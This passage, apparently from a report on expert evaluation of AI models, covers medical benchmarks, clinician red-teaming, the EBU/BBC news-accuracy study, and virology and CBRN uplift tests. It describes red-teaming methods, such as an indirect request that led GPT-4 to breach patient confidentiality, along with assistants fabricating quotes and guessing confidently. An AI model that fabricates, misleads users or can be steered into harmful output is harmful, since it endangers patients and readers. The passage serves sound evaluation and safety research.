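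In April 2026 OpenAI reported scores of 59.0 for its clinicians' product and 43.7 for physicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* notes that the physicians had unlimited time and web access, so haste doesn't explain the gap. The format might explain some of it, because a rubric rewards coverage, whereas a physician answering a colleague normally gives the main point and stops.

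Neowin's *OpenAI launches 'ChatGPT for Clinicians' to streamline medical workflows* lists Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and the base version of GPT-5.4 among the models that scored below the product's 59.0. GPT-5.4 also powers the product, so the product's other features contributed to its score. The base version's score is therefore a better starting point for comparing the companies' models.

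OpenAI favoured cases that were difficult for its own current models, which should have put it at a disadvantage. But the cases originated in conversations with OpenAI's own product, and OpenAI decided what counted as representative, which may have helped it. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

Researchers outside OpenAI have also used the benchmark. *InclusionMed*, from November 2026, includes it in a wider set of medical tests. The April ranking is out of date because OpenAI and Anthropic have both released much stronger models since.

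Before launching the product, OpenAI also asked physicians to review its responses directly. They rated 99.6% as safe and accurate, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*. This is consistent with a score of 59.0, because a safe and accurate response can still lack much of what a rubric asks for on a deliberately hard case. The 99.6% figure is more reassuring, but it depends more on how closely each physician looked, since a reviewer who has to approve or reject a fluent answer may miss an error that a specific criterion would have pointed to.

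### OpenAI's review of mental-health answers

OpenAI has also used clinicians to judge how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, more than 170 of whom helped with this work. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses and compared a new version of GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o. The conversations were chosen because models were likely to respond badly.

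| Type of conversation | Responses reviewed | Fall in undesired responses, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 507 | 42% |

OpenAI reported these results only as relative reductions. A 39% reduction could mean that undesired responses fell from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%, and the difference matters for judging safety.

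The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. OpenAI called this fair and acknowledged that experts sometimes differ over the best response. The improvement could still be real, because if the clinicians' inconsistencies affected both models equally, they would tend to make the difference between the models look smaller. But the disagreement makes the exact percentages less meaningful, and it raises the question of whose judgement the company trains towards when its advisers are split.

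Automatic grading showed a larger improvement. On a separate set of over 1,000 conversations about severe symptoms, the share of responses that complied with OpenAI's guidelines rose from 27% for an earlier GPT-5 to 92% for a later one, so non-compliant responses fell by almost 90%. Because the baseline was not GPT-4o and the conversations were different, the results don't show how much of the gap between this figure and 39% reflects a lenient automatic grader. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing both kinds of grade for the same responses.

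Clinicians could also do more than one of three jobs: writing ideal responses, advising on the approach and rating the models. It makes sense for the people who define good behaviour to help a company produce it, but raters in an independent check should have had no part in writing the standard, because otherwise they may recognise and approve their own advice.

### Clinicians who test models from outside

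In three studies, clinicians without ties to the developers looked for bad answers: the Draelos study, *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025), and *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025).

| | Chang and colleagues | Balazadeh and colleagues | Draelos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
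| Testers | 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals | 46 conference participants, 18 with a clinical background | 15 physicians |
| Models | Four versions of ChatGPT | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3 |
| Material | 376 prompts, 1,504 responses | 32 prompts that led to harmful responses | 222 questions, 888 responses |
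| Result | 20.1% inappropriate | No rate | 21.6% to 43.2% problematic, depending on the model |

All of these models are obsolete, so the percentages are of little use for judging current risks. The studies are still worth reading for the kinds of failure they found and for what conclusions their designs can support.

Chang and colleagues and Balazadeh and colleagues both ran workshops in which clinicians sat with technical people. Unlike contests to trick a chatbot, these workshops asked for requests that a well-meaning clinician might really make. One participant in the Chang workshop asked for a sympathetic letter telling a patient about a brain cancer diagnosis, to be left in the lobby of the patient's workplace, and GPT-4 wrote it. The models answered no when asked directly whether it is appropriate to leave health information in a public place. A physician familiar with confidentiality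 rules would know to try the indirect request.

Participants in the workshop run by Balazadeh and colleagues also found practical failures. A clinician uploaded the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelling the copies as before and after surgery, and GPT-4o described a significant improvement. When asked which of two patients should have priority for a liver transplant, Llama 3 assumed a severity score for the patient whose score was missing and used it to choose the other patient.

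Balazadeh and colleagues could not calculate a rate of harmful answers because participants didn't record the good ones. They repeated the 32 prompts two to four months later. The same problem recurred in 27 of 37 attempts on the models where participants had found it, and in 62 of 103 attempts on other models, so many of the weaknesses were common to several systems. But more than a quarter of the original failures did not recur on the same model, either because the company had changed it or because its answers vary between attempts.

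The 20.1% rate of inappropriate responses reported by Chang and colleagues comes from prompts that participants deliberately made difficult. "Inappropriate" covered factual errors, bias and breaches of privacy as well as danger to patients. Only 71 of the 1,504 responses (4.7%) counted as unsafe.

The final reviewers were six medical students with access to a medical library. Two judged each response and a third broke ties. Students can check a citation or a due date (GPT-3.5 gave one about three months after the patient's last period), but they are less able to spot a treatment plan that an experienced specialist would reject. Since the reviewers settled every classification by agreement, the published rates don't show how often they initially disagreed.

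Chang and colleagues found 81 prompts that GPT-3.5 answered acceptably but at least one newer version did not, and took this as a reason to keep testing new releases. The advice is good, but the number is weaker evidence that the models got worse than it appears. A prompt counted if any of several newer versions failed it, so some prompts would have counted by chance even if every newer version was better than GPT-3.5 overall.

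Draelos and colleagues came closest to measuring a failure rate. They chose the questions in advance from a search engine's lists of common queries and entered each one, with nothing added, into the public version of each chatbot. The physicians, who didn't know which chatbot had written each response, judged 5.0% of Claude's responses unsafe, compared with 13.1% of Llama's and 13.5% of GPT-4o's. One unsafe suggestion was to shake a child's head gently to get playdough out of the ear. Several responses recommended giving infants water, which can kill them.

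A single physician graded all four chatbots' responses to each question, so a strict grader would have been equally strict with each chatbot, and the ranking is fairly trustworthy. The percentages are less trustworthy, because nobody checked whether a second physician would have agreed. For example, GPT-4o advised a parent whose child had swallowed a penny to stay calm, watch the child and call a paediatrician. The grader objected that it should have made sure the object wasn't a button battery, which can be fatal. Many physicians would agree, but others might accept the parent's word and call the response adequate.

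Draelos and colleagues estimate that if 5% of chatbot answers were unsafe, chatbots would give over two million unsafe answers a month in the United States. Their data don't support this estimate, because they chose questions that asked for advice, which carry the most risk, left out requests for general information, and counted every question equally however often people ask it. They also suggest that physicians' own rate of unsafe answers is probably far below 5%, but they didn't have physicians answer the same questions, so the study can't show whether using the chatbots was more dangerous than asking a physician.

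### What medical societies have announced and published

A professional body can recruit far more graders than a research team can by setting up a test at its annual meeting. The Healthcare AI Challenge is the best example. Mass General Brigham's *Groundbreaking Healthcare AI Challenge Launches* lists the hospital group as host and includes Emory Healthcare, the radiology departments of the Universities of Wisconsin and Washington, and the American College of Radiology among the partners. AuntMinnie's *New collaborative plans to rank radiology AI applications* describes the aim as public rankings that would show hospitals, companies and patients how well the products perform.

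At the college's 2025 meeting, each radiology report received an average of about 24 evaluations, compared with two verdicts for a typical HealthBench case. That is enough to distinguish a report that divides radiologists from one that a single radiologist disliked.

The results published in August 2025 were much less detailed. The press release from Harrison.ai, one of the competitors, is titled *Harrison.ai's Foundation Model Achieves Breakthrough Results in Independent US Healthcare AI Challenge*, but its prominent 82% accuracy figure comes from VQA-Rad, a public benchmark, and not from the radiologists at the meeting. A hospital choosing a product would need to know all the competitors' scores, how much the radiologists disagreed and which kinds of report the models got wrong.

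The Radiological Society of North America did better with its chest X-ray benchmark, described earlier, because it published the method and released half of the cases. Other societies have commented on tests they didn't run. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), a commentary from the American Academy of Family Physicians, discusses research in which members of the public consulted chatbots about symptoms. Participants often left out information the chatbot needed, and small changes in wording could lead to very different advice. The commentary concludes that these tools need to get much better at asking questions.

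### What it means when physicians disagree

Some of the disagreement is probably inconsistency within individual physicians, who may judge the same reply differently on different days. Nobody has tested this with HealthBench, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had previously classed as atypical, a borderline category, and gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

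When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians, disagreement fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a few careless graders don't explain it. Differences in the physicians' overall strictness explained just 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Two physicians who are equally strict overall can still object to different replies, so training graders to a common level of strictness wouldn't help much.

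Differences in local practice are harder to study. Countries have different guidelines, drugs and emergency services, so a reply that suits a patient in London may be poor advice in rural Kenya. *ClinConsensus* exists partly because HealthBench doesn't cover Chinese guidelines. The physicians in HealthBench's released data are anonymous, and Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each one's specialty from the cases that person had graded. It is therefore hard to tell whether physicians agree more often when they share a specialty or a country. Where practice does differ, the rubric should state the country or accept each country's answer, because adding more graders from around the world won't produce a better answer key.

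It is tempting to assume that the rest of the disagreement comes from medical questions with no settled answer. HealthBench's data suggest otherwise. A separate group decision by physicians had labelled some conversations by their type of uncertainty, and Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often graders disagreed:

| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
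| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing details or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information was associated with about twice as much disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. However, the labels account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

These figures measure only how often graders agreed on whether a reply met a criterion that somebody else had already chosen. Two physicians can agree that a reply recommends antibiotics and disagree strongly on whether it should. They can also easily agree that a reply acknowledges that medicine has no settled answer, if that is the criterion. Disputes about medicine itself would mostly come up while physicians were writing the rubrics, and the grading data don't record those disputes.

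For someone using the scores, the type of disagreement matters more than the amount. If the graders made slips, adding graders will fix the problem. If a reply is acceptable in one country and wrong in another, a single score is misleading however many graders contribute to it. If the question has several good answers, the minority view deserves credit too. But with only two verdicts per case, nobody can tell which physician is in the minority. Organisers could at least report separate scores for the cases on which physicians agreed and those on which they disagreed.

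Organisers could also reduce disagreement by adding the missing details to each conversation. If the rate for those cases fell to the level of the others, disagreement in this part of HealthBench would fall from about 19% to 13%. But the benchmark would then no longer test whether a model asks for missing information. Real patients leave details out, and noticing the gap is part of a clinician's job. Failure to ask about the patient's history was the most common fault that Draelos and colleagues found. In HealthBench, the criteria about seeking more context had the highest rate of disagreement, at 30%.

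## Public broadcasters test how AI assistants report the news

The BBC led a large study of how AI assistants handle the news, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of 113 public broadcasters in 56 countries, coordinated it. The graders worked for the organisations that ran the study, whereas OpenAI recruited the physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) gives results from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. The broadcasters tested ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, all of which can search the web before answering.

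### Thirty questions and five criteria

The organisers started with popular search queries from BBC audiences, added data from the EBU, and kept the 30 questions that the largest number of participating broadcasters had covered. They did not consider difficulty or try to trick the assistants. The questions ranged from "Who is the Pope?" to "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each newsroom put every question to each assistant in a new chat. The questions began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources, such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, ran the test in both Finnish and Swedish, so there were 23 sets of 120 answers, or 2,760. Refusals, failed attempts and absent graders reduced this to 2,709. Some broadcasters also asked local questions, which brought the total above 3,000, but the main statistics exclude the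 answers to those questions.

Journalists graded each answer on five criteria:

- accuracy, with a separate question about direct quotes
- sourcing: whether the cited sources support the claims
- opinion and fact: whether the answer makes clear which is which
- editorialisation: whether the assistant added a judgement that readers might attribute to the broadcaster
- context: whether a non-expert would get enough information and points of view to understand the answer

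Journalists rated each answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues, or chose "don't know". An issue was significant if it had a material effect on that aspect of the answer. For accuracy, this meant errors that "could materially mislead the reader". Journalists had to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant wrote it, so later developments did not count against it.

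The 271 journalists were not told which assistant had written an answer. Some could probably guess, because Copilot was terse and Perplexity once attached 19 links to an answer. They also knew they were judging a machine, often on how it had treated their own employer's work.

### How far the newsrooms agreed

The central team supplied written and video briefings, with examples of "some" and "significant" issues for every question. Afterwards, a team in each newsroom checked that every significant issue was backed by evidence and correctly classified, and then the central team checked again. These checks focused on answers a journalist had already marked down, so they would have caught unfair criticism more reliably than missed errors.

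The EBU and BBC give no figure for inter-rater agreement, but they do give results by newsroom, which vary widely. The share of answers with a significant issue was 26% in one newsroom's set and 67% in another's. Each set has only about 120 answers, but if all the newsrooms had graded alike and received equally good answers, a share below 30% or above 60% would almost never have occurred by chance.

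Some of the spread may reflect real differences in quality, since assistants could be worse in languages with less training material and some broadcasters' websites may be harder to search. But the organisers accept that newsrooms probably also interpreted the scale differently, and the study's design cannot separate the two explanations. The organisers could have tested this fairly easily by having ARD, ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF, which all worked in German, grade the same 50 answers.

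### What the 45% is made of

Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had at least one issue of any severity. The table shows the percentage of answers with a significant issue. The general accuracy row is calculated from the published counts.

| | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 36 | 37 | 76 | 30 | 45 |
| Sourcing | 24 | 15 | 72 | 15 | 31 |
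| General accuracy | 20 | 18 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| Direct quotes (answers containing any) | 11 | 4 | 20 | 11 | 12 |
| Context | 10 | 23 | 13 | 10 | 14 |
| Opinion and fact | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Editorialisation (answers that used or named the broadcaster) | 4 | 3 | 11 | 7 | 6 |

Gemini did by far the worst overall, almost entirely because of its sourcing. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34%. Gemini had the fewest significant problems with general accuracy, but this advantage disappears in the organisers' own accuracy figure of 20%, which also includes misquotation.

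Under the scoring rule, any answer with no link to a specific page automatically had a significant sourcing issue. An answer that correctly said three countries would host the 2026 World Cup therefore counted toward the 45% if it gave no link. About 42% of Gemini's answers had no such link, which accounts for more than half of its sourcing failures.

Gemini also often wrote "according to RTVE" or "drawing from NPR sources" without citing anything from RTVE or NPR. Graders found unsupported or incorrect claims of this kind in 54% of its answers, compared with at most 4% for any other assistant. The organisers suggest that Gemini may have been responding to the opening request by naming the broadcaster without citing it. The questions were otherwise realistic, but few people ask for a particular public broadcaster when they want news. If the organisers are right, the public would see this problem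 less often.

The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), overstates the rate of misrepresentation at 45%, because it counts faults such as missing links and thin explanations, which don't misrepresent anyone's reporting. A closer figure is the full report's finding that 15% of the answers that drew on a participating broadcaster's work introduced significant inaccuracies, including altered quotes. The true rate was somewhat higher, because this figure leaves out opinions wrongly attributed to broadcasters, but it was probably far below 45%.

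Many of the errors were serious. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three assistants named him as the current pope, and Copilot did so while giving the date of his death. Asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they had not been and that the user might be thinking of a film. Perplexity invented two quotes about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham and altered a third. In Georgia, Perplexity found nothing on the broadcaster's website about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one.

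Sourcing aside, the assistants did worst on stories that had changed quickly or were very detailed. Significant issues affected 47% of answers on the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers on the number of World Cup hosts. An overall error rate therefore depends heavily on which questions the organisers choose. Because every newsroom asked the same 30 questions, the rate is also less precise than 2,709 answers would suggest.

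The organisers acknowledge that all media organisations occasionally make these types of errors, but the journalists didn't evaluate unlabelled summaries by colleagues for comparison. So the study can't show how much worse the assistants were than a hurried reporter, or than the search results a reader would otherwise have used.

### Whether the assistants had improved

The BBC had run a smaller test on its own. For a month, its researchers asked the same four assistants about the news, and BBC journalists with expertise in each topic reviewed the answers (Owen, 2025). Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) reports that 51% of answers had significant issues, 19% of answers citing BBC content introduced factual errors, and 13% of quotes attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article.

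The 51% and 45% figures are not directly comparable because the second study covered many more countries and languages. To measure change, the EBU and BBC compare the BBC's own set of AI answers from each round, 362 in the first and 237 in the second. The share with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. If the answers are treated as independent, the margin of error on that 14-point fall is about 8 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance.

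Changes in method make the improvement harder to interpret. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the second used free ones, which would tend to understate progress. But coordinating 22 broadcasters meant fixing the questions further in advance, so the second round probably covered fewer breaking stories, which would overstate progress. The two rounds also defined some statistics a little differently. The assistants probably improved, but 14 points is only a rough measure of how much.

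### Free versions and old models

The organisers chose free versions because most people use them, and because they think access to accurate news shouldn't depend on paying. Free versions are a good choice for learning what the public was being told, but they make the study poor evidence about frontier models. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o, which was already a year old, and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, which was not Google's most capable model.

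By the time the results came out in October 2025, ChatGPT's free version had moved to a basic form of GPT-5, while Gemini's default was still 2.5 Flash. The organisers argued that free versions had changed less than paid ones. That was a fair argument in 2025, but it doesn't justify applying the percentages to the assistants of late 2026.

Later tests had mixed results. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR, one of the 22 participants, worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had shelled, and every chatbot caught the falsehood. NPR reported that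 the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries shown above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*).

That test included the comparison that the EBU study lacked, and the result favoured the chatbots. But debunking known propaganda is a different task from explaining a tariff formula, and fact-checkers may already have published the answer. Published fact-checks don't always help, though. In the same month, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had written about them. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement, and so lent some legitimacy to conspiracy theories. None of these tests repeated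 the EBU's questions and criteria, so their results can't be used to update the 45%.

### The broadcasters' interest in the result

Broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, and they want control over the use of their work. The Star's *AI developers should counter misinformation and protect fact-based news* (2025) reports that the EBU and the World Association of News Publishers announced a campaign in early May 2025. They demanded, among other things, that AI models use news only with its producer's permission. The newsrooms began collecting the assistants' answers less than three weeks later. One of these newsrooms, CBC/Radio-Canada, was suing OpenAI over copyright. Press Gazette reported that the head of BBC News had already responded to the first study by saying that AI companies were "playing with fire".

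The organisers' answer is mostly their method, which used real audience questions, unnamed assistants, written definitions and a check on every significant issue. They also published the finding that assistants had improved, although it did not help their campaign. NPR's later test is further evidence that participants were willing to publish results that favoured chatbots.

The journalists probably didn't invent errors, since anyone can check facts such as who was pope in May 2025. The broadcasters' interests had more influence on what counted as an error. Editorialisation counted only when readers might blame the broadcaster for it, and some of the objections reflect the rules of public broadcasting. The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected when ChatGPT called certain climate measures "positive", because some people might consider them inadequate or harmful, though many readers would see nothing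 wrong with the word. Stricter or looser rules on impartiality would not have changed the headline figure much, because editorialisation affected only 6% of the relevant answers, but treating missing links differently would have. A reader who distrusts the broadcasters' motives can use the 17% figure for general accuracy, which depends least on the broadcasters' views about how assistants should credit them.

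The broadcasters' interests are most visible in the recommendations. The EBU and BBC ask for publishers to have more control over their content and for public broadcasters to be easier to find in assistants' answers. Neither request follows from the error rate, and more publisher control could make answers worse. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI assistants from their websites, but lifted the blocks for the test and restored them afterwards. The public was therefore using assistants with less access to reliable reporting than the tested ones had. In this respect, the test probably overstated how well the assistants perform in everyday use.

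The broadcasters could have reduced much of the suspicion by releasing every answer with its grade, as First Proof did with its referees' reports. The broadcasters' report contains the totals for each assistant and dozens of examples, but outsiders can't use it to regrade a random sample of the answers.

### What followed

Reuters asked the companies for comment when the results came out, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. The organisers also cite OpenAI research that partly explains the assistants' confident errors: training and testing reward a model for guessing when it is unsure. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. Copilot refused one about a major Norwegian news story, in which a doctor was accused of abusing patients.

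The study left refusals out of its error rates. There were too few to make a difference, but a repeat study should count unjustified refusals as failures, as NIST's ARIA pilot did.

The organisers published the report with a toolkit that contains a checklist for good answers and a classification of errors. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), an invitation to a workshop that December, describes the toolkit as intended to help technology companies evaluate and improve their assistants, and to serve newsrooms and researchers. The toolkit may stay useful for longer than the percentages, since a developer can apply the same categories to each new model.

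The EBU, the news publishers' association and FIPP, another media trade body, launched a campaign called "Facts In: Facts Out", which InPublishing's *News providers worldwide extend invitation to join FACTS IN : FACTS OUT* describes as building on the study. The campaign calls on AI companies to stop distorting news. Liz Corbin, the EBU's director of news, said in FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN : FACTS OUT* that the industry was not making reliability a priority.

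In October 2025 the EBU and its members were also pressing European and national regulators to enforce existing laws on digital services and media pluralism. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still asking for enforceable accountability in July 2026, at an event alongside a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva. This suggests that regulators had not yet met its demands.

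The media authority of North Rhine-Westphalia, in Germany, studied how people really use chatbots to find political information. Its report, *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gespraechspartner* (Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, 2026), argues that earlier research relied almost entirely on idealised prompts, although answers depend strongly on wording. The regulator wants the findings to inform regulation and make audits more realistic. The EBU's questions came from real searches, but people may well phrase questions to a chatbot differently. Asking for a particular broadcaster's sources moved the EBU's test further from ordinary use.

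The EBU had hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis. At the Geneva event it was still quoting the October 2025 figures, so it had probably not completed a second international round by then. Some journalists reported that a single answer could take several hours to check. Full Fact has started its own Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first in a planned series of reports.

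## Virologists and the measurement of dangerous knowledge

An AI model's high score on a virology test is partly a cause for concern, because advice that helps a researcher develop a vaccine may also help someone else make a dangerous virus.

Few people can write such a test, because much of the practical knowledge passes between colleagues in the laboratory and never reaches a textbook, and people face high barriers to working with dangerous viruses. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that these barriers have kept the chances of misuse low. Organisers also can't publish the whole test. Models might train on the questions, as with any held-out set, and the questions and answers could also help an attacker.

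### Building the Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, which also helped organise Humanity's Last Exam. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how SecureBio recruited many of the question writers at the American Society for Virology's annual meeting, after finding the project hard to explain in unsolicited emails. Contributors needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience and had nearly six years on average.

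The 68 contributors wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other virologists reviewed and edited the questions under double-blind conditions. SecureBio then removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. The test covers methods that could serve both good and harmful purposes but leaves out general laboratory methods and some virology that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

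Like the filter for Humanity's Last Exam, this filter could increase the share of questions with wrong answers in the key, but the increase would be large only if non-experts could solve most of the sound questions.

### Why specialists scored 22%

For comparison, SecureBio gave virologists questions from the areas in which they considered themselves most competent. The virologists averaged 22.1%, although *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* notes that they could use the internet. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

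The marking partly explains why specialists did so badly on their own subjects. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from a developer of open-weight models, describes the recommended format. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability q, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting a question with n statements right is:

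qⁿ

If a question has six statements and all must be judged correctly, a person who judges 78% of statements correctly gets about 23% of questions right, and a model that judges 87% correctly gets about 43%. The model's score is nearly double the person's, although it is only nine percentage points better on individual statements. Both score far above random guessing, which would get one question in 64 right.

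SecureBio has another explanation. The answer key records the consensus of a few virologists, and one virologist may not know what the others would say. Models have learned from the whole field's writing and seem good at predicting that consensus.

Another possibility is that some of the answer keys are wrong, or right only in certain laboratories. SecureBio found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. Most of the keys can't be arbitrary, though, because models match them much more often than they would by chance. It is harder to rule out keys based on beliefs that the question writers share with the published literature but that fail in practice.

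The strict marking also increases the effect of small mistakes in the answer key. If 2% of the statements were mislabeled, about 11% of six-statement questions would contain at least one error.

### Scores since 2025

SecureBio's own results on the original test show how quickly models moved past the specialists:

| Tested | Score on the full test | Share of experts outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists (average, own specialities) | 22.1% | – |
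| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release version, April 2026) | 52.0% | 100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored every expert before GPT-5.5 did. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score a margin of 0.3 points either way, but this covers only the variation between at least ten runs of the same test. With a different set of 322 similar questions, the score could easily have differed by five points.

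A revised version with 279 questions appeared in July 2026. The number with images fell from 221 to 172, while the number without rose from 101 to 107, so the revision did more than delete faulty questions. Reflection AI ran 13 open-weight models on the 107 text-only questions, on which experts had scored 21.1%. GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4%, and Reflection's Beam tied for third with 52%. With so few questions, the order of the leading models is uncertain, but their lead over the experts is much too large to be due to chance. These scores aren't comparable with GPT-5.5's 52.0%, which includes questions with images.

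Refusals also complicate the scores. Reflection AI marked every refusal on this test as a wrong answer, so a cautious model could look ignorant. Mistaking caution for ignorance would be dangerous with an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads it can try to train it to stop refusing. SecureBio reports refusals separately. On its companion test about especially dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions.

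### The novice laboratory trial

A written test can't show whether a model would help an untrained person do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

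The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and they could try each task as often as they liked. They had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models, but no scientific instruction. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and included o3. The developers' safety classifiers were off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

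The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did, a difference well within what chance would produce.

This is weak evidence that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut completion by three quarters or more than doubled it.

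Other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. But this was one of several comparisons, and people who keep attending may differ from those who drop out.

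The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. These 21 results overlap, because the same people appear at every step and someone who gets further on one step is likely to be ahead on the next. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers decided to pool the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

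The models tested are also old. GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks of the trial, and current models are much stronger. More people may also become practised at getting useful answers from AI. On the other hand, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

### How a model can beat experts and barely help novices

In the VCT, a virologist has already noticed the problem, chosen the relevant details and described them in the right vocabulary, whereas a novice may not realise that anything has gone wrong. Novices are also less able to recognise bad advice. In one of the laboratory tasks, the models often gave incorrect technical details. Participants with AI ordered their materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones.

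Some skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In the AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at the cell culture task, so heavier use alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

Studies of written and computer-based work found larger effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists one in which 57 novices were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks with AI as without it. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and uplift is the help a model adds to what people could do without it.) If novices can get good written answers from a model, much of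 the difficulty in the laboratory trial probably lay in carrying them out. The two studies used different people and tasks, so this conclusion is tentative.

A long project can also fail at many steps. Suppose a project has ten steps and a novice has a 75% chance of completing each one, which gives about a 6% chance of finishing. If a model raises the chance at each step to 80%, the chance of finishing rises to about 11%. The benefit at any one step is hard to notice, but the chance of finishing nearly doubles, and the trial would have missed an effect of that size about two times in three.

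SecureBio anticipated the objection that only an expert could ask the questions in its test. It replied that tutorials, manuals and AI models can bring a novice to the point where expert advice becomes useful. The AI group's progress through the intermediate steps gives this some support, but very few people in either group completed all the steps.

### Sixty-seven experts and 527 attack plans

Developers can't let anyone carry out an attack to see whether it works, so some uplift studies have experts grade written plans. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, had non-experts write plans for imaginary attacks with and without a pre-release model. The study had 527 usable participants (called "red teams" in the paper) across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios.

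Two kinds of expert graded the plans. Technical experts judged the science, while operational experts, with backgrounds in subjects such as terrorism research, intelligence and policing, judged whether an attacker could carry out the rest without being caught. At least two experts of each kind graded every plan, without knowing whether its writer had used the model. If their scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or 30 points on a percentage scale, the organisers brought in another expert. Each plan therefore had four to six graders, and the organisers averaged their scores.

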